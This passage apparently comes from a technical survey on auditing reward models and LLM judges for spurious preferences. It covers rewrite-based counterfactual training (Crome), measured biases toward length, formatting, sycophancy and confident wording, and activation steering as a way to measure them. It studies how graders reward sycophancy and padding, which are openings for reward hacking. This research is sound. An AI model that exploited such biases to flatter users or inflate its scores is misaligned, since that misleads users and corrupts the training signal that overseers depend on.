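Developers can also use rewrites to make a reward model less sensitive to spurious features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduced Crome, a method that does this without a list of the spurious features. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash names five attributes that determine the quality of an answer, such as accuracy and completeness. It then rewrites the rejected answer to improve one attribute, or the chosen answer to weaken one. Each rewrite forms a training pair with its original, and the better version gets the "chosen" label.

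Crome also attaches pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them as ties. Neither answer is relevant, so a difference in style should not matter. The loss for a tie depends on the difference Δ between the two scores:

tie loss = −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

This is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal and rises to 1.55 when they are three points apart. The final training set was about 3.5 times the size of the original.

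Crome raised the RewardBench accuracy of a Bradley-Terry reward model built on Gemma 2 9B from 79.1% to 85.5%. On reWordBench, which alters the same examples in ways that should not affect the ranking, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 69.8%. An earlier augmentation method, which adds a similar amount of data by recombining existing answers, reached 83.5% and 65.7%. Imperfect rewrites are evidently good enough to train on. They are a bigger problem for measurement, because a developer can test the trained reward model on human-labelled pairs, while an auditor has no independent measure of the true effect.

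Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that changing exactly one attribute is difficult and that faulty rewrites add noise. They also say that some spurious features get "dragged along" when a quality attribute changes, which is one reason they use the tie pairs. In their theoretical analysis, they assume that each rewrite is a perfect counterfactual in which all the spurious features stay fixed, and they describe the analysis's guarantees as indicative of how the method might work.

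The worked example, a request for a table of two causes of global warming, shows how attributes overlap. The five attributes include format and conciseness, so layout and length count as part of quality. A second prompt is used to check each rewrite for unintended changes. This check ruled out one of the ten rewrites, which was meant to make the rejected answer more concise. It accepted another that was meant to reduce clarity and had deleted the explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat. Gemini had listed that kind of explanation under both completeness and clarity, so a score difference between the two versions would reflect both attributes.

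## What text edits have found about length, formatting, sycophancy and hedging

Most of the evidence from text edits comes from two studies. Bharadwaj and colleagues edited answers to open-ended questions and asked people which version they preferred. Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they could check a reward model against correct answers instead of human preferences. The studies complement each other because people's preferences can themselves be spurious, while questions with known answers show little about how a reward model treats advice or essays. Several narrower studies add detail on single features.

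### Comparing graders with people

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested length, structure (their term for list-like formatting), sycophancy, jargon and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). Each sycophancy question contains an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" GPT-4o wrote the answers and made the pairs by double rewriting.

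Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The graders were four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference collection, and three language models acting as judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three judges are now several generations old. The study uses two measures:

- **Skew:** the share of pairs in which the grader prefers the version with more of the feature.
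- **Miscalibration:** the share of pairs in which the grader and the human majority prefer different versions.

An ideal grader would have the same skew as people, which need not be 50%, and no miscalibration. A grader can match people's skew and still disagree with them on every pair. For example, if people prefer the longer version in only the first 50 of 100 pairs, and the grader prefers it in only the other 50, both have a skew of 50%. Skew and miscalibration also ignore the size of the score difference. A skew of 90% could come from differences too small to affect training, so skew can't replace the average treatment effect.

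Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. A reward model tended to prefer responses with the added feature (average correlation +0.36), while people slightly preferred responses without it (−0.12).

Some of the disagreement is noise in the human votes. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement score that counts a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as 2/3. Three annotators choosing at random between two responses would be unanimous a quarter of the time and score 75%. The real annotators scored 80.7% on structure, 74.1% on sycophancy and 71.9% on length. The comparison is approximate because they could also declare a tie, but a grader can't be expected to match such unstable majorities. So for length and sycophancy, the difference in skew is better evidence than the miscalibration rate.

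### Length

The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. GPT-4o wrote the longer versions under an instruction to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, which mostly produces padding. People may react differently when the extra words add new information.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) separated padding from information in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They split response quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and information mass, which they measured as conditional entropy. They had GPT-4 answer the 805 AlpacaEval prompts under various instructions, and a GPT-4 judge compared each answer with GPT-4's ordinary answer to the same prompt.

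Pasting the same answer three times added length but no information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers full of broad, unrelated details did much worse than ordinary ones. But with GPT-4 as the judge, answers written under instructions to be comprehensive had a win rate of 65.8%, compared with 16.0% for answers written under instructions to be brief. With human judges, the rates were 61.6% and 10.8%. The gap was about 50 points in both cases, so this test provides no evidence that the GPT-4 judge valued length more than people did.

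Hu and colleagues also scored the answers with ten reward models. All ten gave the brief answers the lowest average score and the detailed answers the highest. Hu and colleagues call this length bias, but the detailed answers contained more information and people preferred them too, so the ranking may well be right. The average score rose by 2.08 points from brief to ordinary answers and by only 0.86 from ordinary to detailed ones. Lamparth and colleagues cite a similar finding from later work, in which the reward rose little with length beyond roughly 100 tokens. They interpret this as diminishing information per token.

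Fein and colleagues tested how padding affects reward models' scores on grade-school mathematics problems, holding correctness fixed. They used Llama 3.1 8B to pad the correct solutions by explaining each step at greater length. The table shows the share of problems on which each reward model scored the correct solution above a wrong solution of ordinary length.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution | Change (points) |
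|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The older DeBERTa model can't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length. It does well when the correct solutions are padded only because they are then longer than the wrong ones. Padding a correct solution makes the four newer models more likely to score a wrong one above it. Fein and colleagues suggest that developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove length bias.

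A small penalty for padding would be reasonable, because concise solutions are better, but it should not make a correct solution score lower than a wrong one. The padding could also have introduced faulty steps, because the prompt required only that the final answer stay the same.

The Skywork reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured padding on average, while those that Fein and colleagues tested penalised it. Fein and colleagues used a later generation, trained on newly curated data, which may explain the difference. The tasks also differed, and a reward model could penalise padding in a mathematical proof but not in a chat answer.

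### Formatting

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, the reward models' strongest preference was for structure. They scored the more structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs. People preferred that version about as often, and miscalibration was only 12.6%, so judged against human preferences, this was the least spurious of the preferences studied.

People preferred structure much more strongly in the edited pairs than in the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that structure is more noticeable in these pairs because little else differs. This also limits what can be concluded from the human votes, since annotators who spend a few minutes on a task may prefer an easily skimmed list even when connected prose would explain the point better.

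In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined individual formatting features. They collected responses from seven open language models and made 200 pairs for each feature by removing it from responses that contained it. Seven graders compared the two versions in each pair. The table shows how often the version with the feature won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Grader | Bold | List | Emoji | Link | Affirmative tone |
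|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, a judge | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic, a judge | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 75.0% | 85.0% |
| Pairwise model built on Llama 3 8B | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 84.8% | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% | 28.5% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% | 30.5% |
| Zephyr | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 58.0% | 21.0% |

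Zephyr has no separate reward model. Its developers trained the policy directly on preference pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its score for a response is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability after this training to its probability before.

With 200 pairs, a grader that ignored a feature would usually have a win rate between 43% and 57%. Nearly every figure in the table outside that range reflects a real preference for or against the edited text. Six of the seven graders strongly preferred bold type, but win rates for emojis ranged from 15% to 97%.

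The bold type result is the easiest to interpret, because removing bold leaves every word in place. Removing a link also removes information, and turning a list into prose can make the response read worse. Zhang and colleagues edited each response once, in one direction, so these side effects don't cancel out. Their results apply only to responses that already had the feature.

A reward model can acquire a formatting preference from very little data. Zhang and colleagues trained one on preference pairs after removing every example with a list, and it preferred lists 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the list version always won. These made up 0.7% of the data and raised the rate to 77.5%. The same share of bold examples raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

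Broad features such as "formatting" may also miss much of what changes a score. He and colleagues trained a language model to propose specific behaviours and compared it with a method that edits responses along predefined attributes. Across three reward models, 19 to 23% of the predefined attributes changed the score as expected both when added and when removed, compared with 38 to 48% of the specific behaviours.

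### Sycophancy

Bharadwaj and colleagues' sycophancy edit changed the tone by prompting GPT-4o to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language without going "over the top". People preferred the more agreeable version about half the time, the reward models slightly less often, and the language models acting as judges 75 to 85% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar split for affirmative tone, a milder feature than agreement with an opinion. GPT-4 Turbo and Skywork-Critic, both language models that give verdicts, preferred it in at least 85% of pairs, while no other grader did so in more than 60%. A reward model trained on preference data labelled by such judges could learn the same preference.

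A judge may reward sycophancy even when instructed not to. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, Google's open language model, which judged responses using Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The reward model gives a separate weight to each behaviour in a rubric. Its weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy. Penalising sycophancy in the reward model made the reward model less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

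Most of the opinions in Bharadwaj and colleagues' questions have no correct answer, so their test can't show whether a grader would rank agreement above correctness. Fein and colleagues tested this by having the user suggest an answer that was either right or wrong. The table shows how often each reward model then ranked the user's answer first.

| Reward model | Agreed with a wrong user | Agreed with a right user |
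|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The last column helps to separate deference from instability. Each reward model ranked the right answer first without a suggestion, so a user's endorsement of it should not change the ranking. Yet when users endorsed the right answer, the DeBERTa model ranked a wrong one first about 40% of the time. It ranked the user's answer first about equally often whether that answer was right or wrong, so much of its apparent sycophancy may be a general sensitivity to changes in the prompt. The AllenAI model shows much clearer evidence of deference. It almost never ranked a wrong answer first when the user endorsed the right one, but when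 the user suggested a wrong answer, it ranked that answer first in 58.3% of cases.

Rates of agreement with a wrong user differed widely between question sets, which an average over the sets does not show. The AllenAI model agreed with a wrong user on 26.5% of questions in PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with plausible wrong answers, and on 75.6% of the mathematics problems. For the Skywork model built on Llama, the rates were 11.7% and 51.0%. Perhaps these reward models' mathematical judgements are easier to overturn, but the test did not measure how much higher the right answer scored than the wrong one before the user gave an opinion.

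In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) compared, for each prompt, the average reward of responses that endorse a user's false belief with that of responses that correct it. Endorsing the belief earned a higher average reward on a nontrivial fraction of benchmark prompts. A reward model can therefore favour correction overall and still reward agreement on particular subjects.

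### Hedging and stated confidence

Fein and colleagues proposed an ideal ranking of answers, from best to worst: direct correct, hedged correct, hedged wrong, direct wrong. They tested reward models against it using two fixed openings, "The answer is" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Fixed wording avoids the unintended changes that a rewriter makes, but the hedged opening is longer and the test covers only one way of expressing doubt.

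The reward models usually preferred the direct version of a correct answer to the hedged version, as they should. When the four newer models ranked the correct answer first, they preferred its direct version 85 to 100% of the time, depending on the question set. But the reward models penalized hedging far too heavily. Hedging the correct answer while leaving the wrong answer direct reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the mathematics problems, the four newer models preferred a hedged correct answer to a direct wrong one only 25 to 47% of the time.

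The last two columns below show how often each reward model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer. A sound reward model would prefer it close to 100% of the time.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer hedges (points) | Hedged wrong answer preferred, mathematics | Hedged wrong answer preferred, PlausibleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa | 9.4 | 26.7% | 31.2% |
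| AllenAI, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 22.6 | 5.6% | 62.6% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 23.1 | 3.3% | 23.9% |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 27.1 | 0.7% | 8.3% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 0.6B | 30.6 | 1.8% | 6.0% |

The AllenAI model on PlausibleQA is an exception. When it ranked the correct answer first, it preferred the direct version of that answer 84.6% of the time. When it ranked another answer first, it preferred the direct version of the correct answer only 23.5% of the time. It favored directness when it ranked the correct answer first and hedging when it did not, as a good grader should. On the mathematics problems, the same model preferred the direct version more than 99% of the time in both cases.

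Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, used an even smaller edit. They added a line such as "Confidence: 2" to the end of each response in pairs from RewardBench. In a prompt, they told the reward model that responses should state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. High scores were random numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores random numbers from 0 to 3.

When two copies of the same response differed only in their stated confidence score, every reward model tested favoured the copy with the higher score, to varying degrees. This held for both the better and the worse response in each preference pair. The reward models chose the worse response much more often when it had a high score and the better response had a low one. The bias was weaker without the prompt asking for a confidence score, so part of it may come from that explicit request.

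Favouring high confidence is a mistake only when the response is bad, and the worse response in a RewardBench pair isn't always wrong. Fein and colleagues also ran a test tied to correctness. They labelled correct answers with low, medium or high confidence, using words because some reward models favour particular numbers, and tested whether each reward model preferred higher confidence on the questions it could answer. The rank correlation was 0.35 for the Skywork model built on Llama, 0.27 for the AllenAI model, 0.18 and 0.07 for the two Skywork models built on Qwen3, and zero for the DeBERTa model. The better models' preference for confidence therefore gives some information about whether they can answer the question.

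Vagueness is a different fault from hedging, because a vague answer can sound completely confident. The reward models preferred the vaguer answer in about 61% of Bharadwaj and colleagues' pairs and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. Structure may explain some of this, because these reward models strongly prefer structured answers. In the paper's printed example, the vague answer is a series of labelled points, while the specific one is ordinary prose.

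### Retraining on edited pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used edits to try to remove these preferences. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these edited pairs per feature. The average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points, and average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed.

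Most of the improvement in miscalibration came from jargon and vagueness, where it fell by 17.0 and 22.7 points. Miscalibration on length fell by 3.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval for the change from −17.8 to +11.0. It rose by 4.7 points for structure and 3.8 for sycophancy, and both intervals also include zero. The new pairs always put the feature in the losing response, which trains the reward model to penalize it uniformly. That helps when a reward model favors a feature more than people do, but for structure and sycophancy the reward models' skew was already no greater than people's.

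Leng and colleagues instead taught the reward model when confidence is appropriate. Their loss has one term for the chosen response and one for the rejected response:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

"High" and "low" are the confidence scores attached to each response. The first term rewards high confidence in the better response, and the second rewards low confidence in the worse one. After this training, both reward models tested preferred low confidence on rejected responses, but their preference for high confidence on good responses weakened. Removing a concept direction from the activations is an alternative that needs no retraining.

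### Biases that change sign

The direction of a bias often depends on the reward model. In Fein and colleagues' length test, one of the five reward models gained from padding and the other four lost. The average change was −4.8 points, smaller in size than the change in any single model, because the one gain offset much of the losses. The effect of hedging was more consistent, and all five models lost accuracy when the correct answer was hedged.

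Training data probably explains many of these differences. Zhang and colleagues point out that FsfairX's preferences match the statistics of its training data, which favoured most of the formatting features but not exclamation marks. Developers of newer reward models deliberately changed their training data with respect to length, and the length bias reversed.

Results for one reward model don't reliably predict results for another, even when the second is a corrected version of the first. OffsetBias was made by further training FsfairX on data meant to reduce several biases, though not formatting bias. After that training, the preference for bold type fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, while the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

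## How steering measures reward sensitivity

Steering changes the reward model's activations and leaves the text of each audited response alone. This avoids a problem with text edits, which is that the rewriter can change features other than the one being tested. The auditor still needs contrasting texts to find the concept direction, but can then add that direction to the model's activations for any response, in any amount.

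### The procedure

A steering test has six steps:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in one feature, such as the same answer with and without a hedge.
2. Run every text through the reward model and record its activation at a chosen layer, usually at the last token.
3. Subtract the activation without the feature from the activation with it, and average the differences over all pairs.
4. Divide the average by its own length to get a direction of length 1.
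5. Add a multiple of this direction to the activations of other responses at the same layer, and let the later layers run as usual.
6. Record the reward at several doses and fit a straight line to get the dose-response slope.

With h⁺ and h⁻ for the two activations in a pair, ‖d‖ for the length of d, and α for the dose:

d = average of (h⁺ − h⁻), v = d / ‖d‖, steered activation = h + αv

Nadaf's library follows this procedure at the last token of the final layer unless the user chooses another layer. It uses doses of ±0.5, ±1 and ±2.

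Averaging removes differences that vary from pair to pair but keeps anything that always accompanies the feature. The hedged opening that Fein and colleagues use is always longer than the direct one, so their hedging direction may partly encode length. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) avoided a similar problem in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, where they extracted a sycophancy direction from language models using multiple-choice questions in which answer A or B agrees with the user. They made A the agreeable answer in exactly half of the 450 pairs, so the direction could not encode a preference for a letter.

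Another way to find a direction is to train a linear classifier to separate examples of a concept from random examples, then take the direction perpendicular to its boundary, as *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) did for image classifiers. In *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026), results based on such classifiers varied considerably between runs, while a covariance formula gave much more stable results. For yes-or-no labels, that formula gives a direction proportional to the difference of means.

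### A small example

In a simplified example, a reward model's activation at a middle layer has only two numbers, (c, u), where c is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and u is 0 for a direct answer and 1 for a hedged one. The later layers limit u to the range from −1 to 1 and multiply it by c, so the final activation is (c, c × u). The head has weights w = (2, −1) and no constant.

| Answer | Middle activation | Final activation | Score |
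|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, direct | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| Correct, hedged | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Wrong, hedged | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −1 |
| Wrong, direct | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | −2 |

As in the earlier hedging example, a hedge costs a correct answer one point and gains a wrong answer one point.

Suppose the auditor has four pairs, three with correct answers and one with a wrong answer. At the middle layer, hedging changes every activation by (0, 1), so d and v are both (0, 1). At the final layer, hedging changes the activations for the correct answers by (0, 1) and for the wrong one by (0, −1). The average difference d is (0, 0.5), which again gives v = (0, 1).

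### At the final layer, steering repeats a text test

The reward is a linear function of the final activation, so the effect of steering there follows from one line of algebra:

r(h + αv) = w·(h + αv) + b = r(h) + α(w·v)

The slope is w·v, which equals the length of w times the cosine of the angle between w and v. In the example, w has length 2.24 and the cosine is −0.45, so the slope is −1. The auditor can calculate the slope without running the model again.

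A plot of reward against dose is therefore a straight line with the same slope for every response. A random direction would also produce a straight line, so a straight line at this layer is not evidence that the model represents the concept as a direction. It also shows nothing about how the model computes the score. Aslam and colleagues prove the equivalent result for classifiers that end in a linear layer.

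The result becomes more revealing when the auditor adds d itself, without dividing it by its length. The reward then changes by:

w·d = average of (w·h⁺ − w·h⁻) = average of (r⁺ − r⁻)

The value of w·d is exactly the average difference in score between the contrasting texts. In the example, the four differences are −1, −1, −1 and +1, which average −0.5, and w·d is also −0.5. The auditor could have obtained this number by scoring the eight texts, without reading or changing the activations.

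Final-layer steering therefore has all the weaknesses of the text pairs behind it. If the rewriter corrected spelling whenever it added a hedge, the slope also includes the reward for correct spelling. If the auditor used two groups of texts instead of matched pairs, w·d is the naive estimate and is confounded in the same way.

Steering at this layer also loses information from the pairs. The slope of −1 applies to both correct and wrong answers, although hedging a wrong answer raises its score. An auditor who examined the four score differences separately would see that one has the opposite sign. With two correct and two wrong answers, the differences would cancel completely, leaving no direction to add.

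Null-space projection at the final layer depends on the same slope, w·v. It changes a response's score by −(v·h)(w·v), where v·h is the amount of the concept in the response. In the example, every correct answer then scores 2 and every wrong answer scores −2, whether hedged or not. The projection removes the reward model's sensible treatment of hedging along with any spurious preference.

The algebra does help to explain the size of an effect, because it splits the average score difference into three factors:

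average score difference = ‖w‖ × ‖d‖ × cosine of the angle between w and d

A feature may have little effect on the score because it barely changes the activation, or because it changes the activation in a direction that the head gives little weight. Scores alone are not enough to distinguish these cases.

### The final normalisation

Most transformers rescale the activation before it reaches the head. In Llama models, this step divides h by its root mean square (RMS), a measure of the typical size of its numbers, and then multiplies each number by a learned factor. One can fold the learned factors into w exactly, but not the division, because the divisor depends on the response and the dose. Nadaf's analysis treats the whole step as part of w, but the model runs still apply it.

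With the division included, the slope at zero dose is:

slope = (‖w‖ / RMS(h)) × [cos(w, v) − cos(w, h) × cos(h, v)]

The second term in the brackets is small when the concept direction is nearly perpendicular to the activation. The slope is then close to the simple formula divided by RMS(h), and varies between responses only as much as RMS(h) does. Nadaf's results for Skywork fit this well because the measured slope divided by the cosine between w and v is between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts.

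The line also stays nearly straight if the dose is small compared with the activation. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 2 to an activation of length 100 changes its length by only 0.02%. In the two-number example, the activations are so short that the curve bends right away. With the division included, the direct correct answer scores 2.83 at dose 0, 1.00 at dose 1 and 0.00 at dose 2. As the dose grows further, the score levels off at −1.41.

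The levelling off is general. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that a steered transformer's output at very large doses depends only on the direction, because the normalisation shrinks everything else towards zero. The same argument applies to a reward head, so every response gets the same reward at a large enough dose. An auditor can avoid these complications by adding the direction after the normalisation, which makes the identity with the text test exact.

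### Scores from a language model judge

A judge that writes verdicts has no reward head, so the auditor has to record another number. The probabilities the judge assigns to each verdict are a better choice than the verdict itself, because they change smoothly with the dose, while the verdict stays the same until the dose is large enough to flip it. For yes-or-no verdicts, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO.

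For ratings, *TrustJudge* (2025) uses the expected rating, which weights each possible rating by its probability. Suppose a judge assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to ratings of 3, 4 and 5, giving an expected rating of 4.2. If steering changes the probabilities to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, the expected rating rises to 4.3, while the most likely rating is still 4. This advantage in detecting small changes shrinks for judges that reason in writing before they answer. According to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), their rating probabilities are often concentrated on one value.

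The difference between the log-probabilities of two verdicts is the closest equivalent of a reward. A language model computes a score for each possible next token by multiplying the final activation by that token's own weight vector. To turn the scores into log-probabilities, it subtracts the same amount from all of them, and this amount cancels in the difference:

log P(yes) − log P(no) = (w_yes − w_no)·h

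So a judge does have a linear head for this measure, and final-layer steering again only repeats a text test. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) records a linear measure of this kind, the difference between the scores for the correct answer and the wrong answer that the user suggested. The expected rating is not linear in h, so its dose-response curve can bend even at the final layer.

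Comparing two verdicts can mislead if steering makes the judge likely to write something other than either one. In their multiple-choice tests, Yang and colleagues therefore ignore any steering strength at which the combined probability of A and B falls below half its unsteered value.

### At a middle layer, the slope is an average gradient

Let G stand for everything between a middle layer and the score. For small doses at that layer:

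G(h + αv) ≈ G(h) + α(∇G·v) + ½α²(vᵀHv)

The gradient ∇G lists how fast the reward changes with each number in the activation. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. The slope at zero dose is therefore ∇G·v, averaged over the audit set. Kim and colleagues define a model's sensitivity to a concept in the same way. The third term is the curvature, which matters more as the dose grows.

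Steering the example's two direct answers at each layer gives these scores:

| Dose | Correct answer, final layer | Wrong answer, final layer | Correct answer, middle layer | Wrong answer, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| −1 | 3 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | −4 | 1 | −1 |
| Fitted slope | −1 | −1 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

Steering at the middle layers correctly shows that hedging lowers the scores of correct answers and raises those of wrong ones. It can show this because it adds the hedge before the later layers combine it with the model's estimate of correctness. The auditor still has to look at correct and wrong answers separately to see the two effects.

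The fitted slope of −0.6 understates the effect of a small dose, which is −1 per unit. The limit on u prevents any further change beyond a dose of 1 in either direction, and fitting a line through the flat parts pulls the slope toward zero. An auditor can avoid this by using smaller doses or calculating the gradient directly. However, the gradient doesn't show that the effect stops growing at a dose of 1, so the full curve is more informative than either number.

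Kim and colleagues calculated the gradient along v for each image and reported only the share of images for which it was positive. This share is too crude a measure for rewards, because a tiny preference and a huge one could both give 100%. *CEBaB* (2022), which tests explanations of text classifiers, uses the size of the gradient instead. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) measures the effect of a full-sized step along the direction, which captures non-linear behaviour that a gradient misses.

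Adding d at a middle layer does not necessarily change the reward by the average score difference between the texts. It does in the example, where hedging one of the direct answers and steering it by d give the same score, but only because hedging there changes nothing except u and stays within the limits. In a real network, the two scores can differ, so middle-layer steering can provide evidence that is not available from the text pairs.

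The slope also depends on the layer. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along a direction for agreement and found large effects at layer 8 but almost none at layer 24. A single slope may therefore reflect the auditor's choice of layer as much as the model's preference. Measuring at other layers near the end may add little to the final-layer result. Aslam and colleagues found that, in image and text classifiers, the four layers before the last gave mostly the same results as the last layer about which concepts mattered.

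*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing layers by how well the contrasting texts separate, measured as the distance between the two groups' means along the direction, in standard deviations. On multiple-choice tests of three language models, steering only at the three layers with the best separation achieved a median of 97% of the gain from the best layer, with 15 steered runs instead of 110. This shortcut is less necessary for reward models, because they produce a score without generating any text, so an auditor can usually test every layer and report them all.

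### One token or all tokens

At the final layer, only the last token matters, because the head reads nothing else. At a middle layer, later attention steps still have to bring information from the earlier tokens to the last one. Adding the direction only at the last token leaves that information unchanged. Adding it at every token changes it too, and the slope becomes a sum over all the tokens:

slope = sum over tokens t of (∇G at token t)·v

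Suppose the later layers in the example calculate u as 0.4 times its value at the last token plus 0.6 times its average over the earlier tokens. A dose of 1 at the last token lowers the direct correct answer's score by 0.4 points, while the same dose at every token lowers it by 1 point. An auditor who compared a last-token slope from one reward model with an all-token slope from another could therefore mistake a difference in where the dose was applied for a difference between the models.

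Studies differ in which tokens they steer. Yang and colleagues steer every token. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* steers only the last token of the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues mainly steer the whole prompt but also test the last token alone. In a reward model, steering every token also steers the user's message. This is a particular problem for sycophancy, where the reward should depend on what the user believes. Steering only the response's tokens keeps the user's message fixed.

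The auditor must also choose which tokens to use when extracting the direction. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (2026) averages the activations over all the answer's tokens, while Fein and colleagues use the last token. The last token is the natural choice at the final layer, but at a middle layer its activation may not yet encode the feature, so averaging over the answer is safer.

### Units for the dose

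A steering dose has to be interpreted relative to the size of the activations it is added to. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, steered language models along a direction that separates models trained on correct answers from models trained on wrong ones. Across seven runs with five kinds of model, the average length of the activations at the steered layer ranged from 29 to 126, so a dose of 1 would be 3.5% of the activation in one model and 0.8% in another. In a pilot that used fixed doses, two of the seven runs showed exactly zero effect. The study measured the share of answers that were wrong, so a dose too small to change any answer would produce this result. A reward would still move slightly at such a dose, but slopes of reward against dose would not be comparable between models with different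 activation sizes.

Zolfaghari then set the doses to one and two times the average activation length. All seven runs now showed some effect, but the effect did not rise or fall steadily with the dose in any of them. In one run, 47% of answers were wrong without steering, 70% at a dose of −2 and 72% at +2. A straight line fitted to that run would be almost flat, even though both doses had a large effect. Many of the sampled texts at these doses were repeated words or fragments, so the steering had probably damaged the model instead of making it more or less honest.

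A smaller share of the activation's length is a more sensible dose. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) sets the dose this way for each activation, with c as the chosen share:

steered activation = h + c‖h‖v

This makes the push equally large, relative to the activation, in every model. The normalisation steps inside a transformer respond to the activation's direction more than to its length, and how far a push changes that direction depends on the ratio of the push's length to the activation's. A perpendicular push of 10 units turns an activation of length 126 by about 5 degrees and one of length 29 by about 19 degrees.

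But the same share may be far more than hedging ever changes an activation and far less than length does. Measuring doses against the natural gap ‖d‖, the norm of the average activation difference between the contrasting texts, accounts for this. *Steering Awareness* (2025) leaves the direction unnormalised, so a dose of 1 adds the full average difference. Hundia and colleagues define a related scale on which the average text without the feature is at −1 and the average text with it is at +1, so adding d moves an activation up by 2. A typical direct answer steered by 3d would end at +5, five times as far from the midpoint as a typical hedged answer. This scale shows when a dose pushes activations outside their normal range. Yang and colleagues measure doses in standard deviations of the contrast texts along the direction, which serves a similar purpose.

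The choice of unit can change which of two features seems to affect the reward more. In the example, the final-layer slope for hedging is −1 and the natural gap is 0.5, so hedging lowers the reward by 0.5 points on average. Suppose the same reward model has a slope of only +0.2 for length, but the natural gap between short and long answers is 6. Length then raises the reward by 1.2 points. The effect of hedging looks five times as large as that of length per unit of activation, but the effect of length is more than twice as large per natural gap. The comparison per natural gap is more relevant to training, because a policy can change the reward only by writing different text. However, it depends on the auditor's texts, since longer padding or stronger hedges would widen the gap.

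### Controls

Steering in almost any direction changes the reward a little, so the auditor needs to know how much of the effect comes from the concept. The simplest control is to add random directions of the same size. At the final layer, a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine with w of about 1/√4096, or 0.016. Nearly any direction taken from real text will have a larger cosine, because texts differ in ways that affect their scores. A larger effect than random directions produce is therefore weak evidence at this layer. Random directions are more useful at a middle layer, where they show how much the reward changes when the auditor disturbs the network without targeting a concept.

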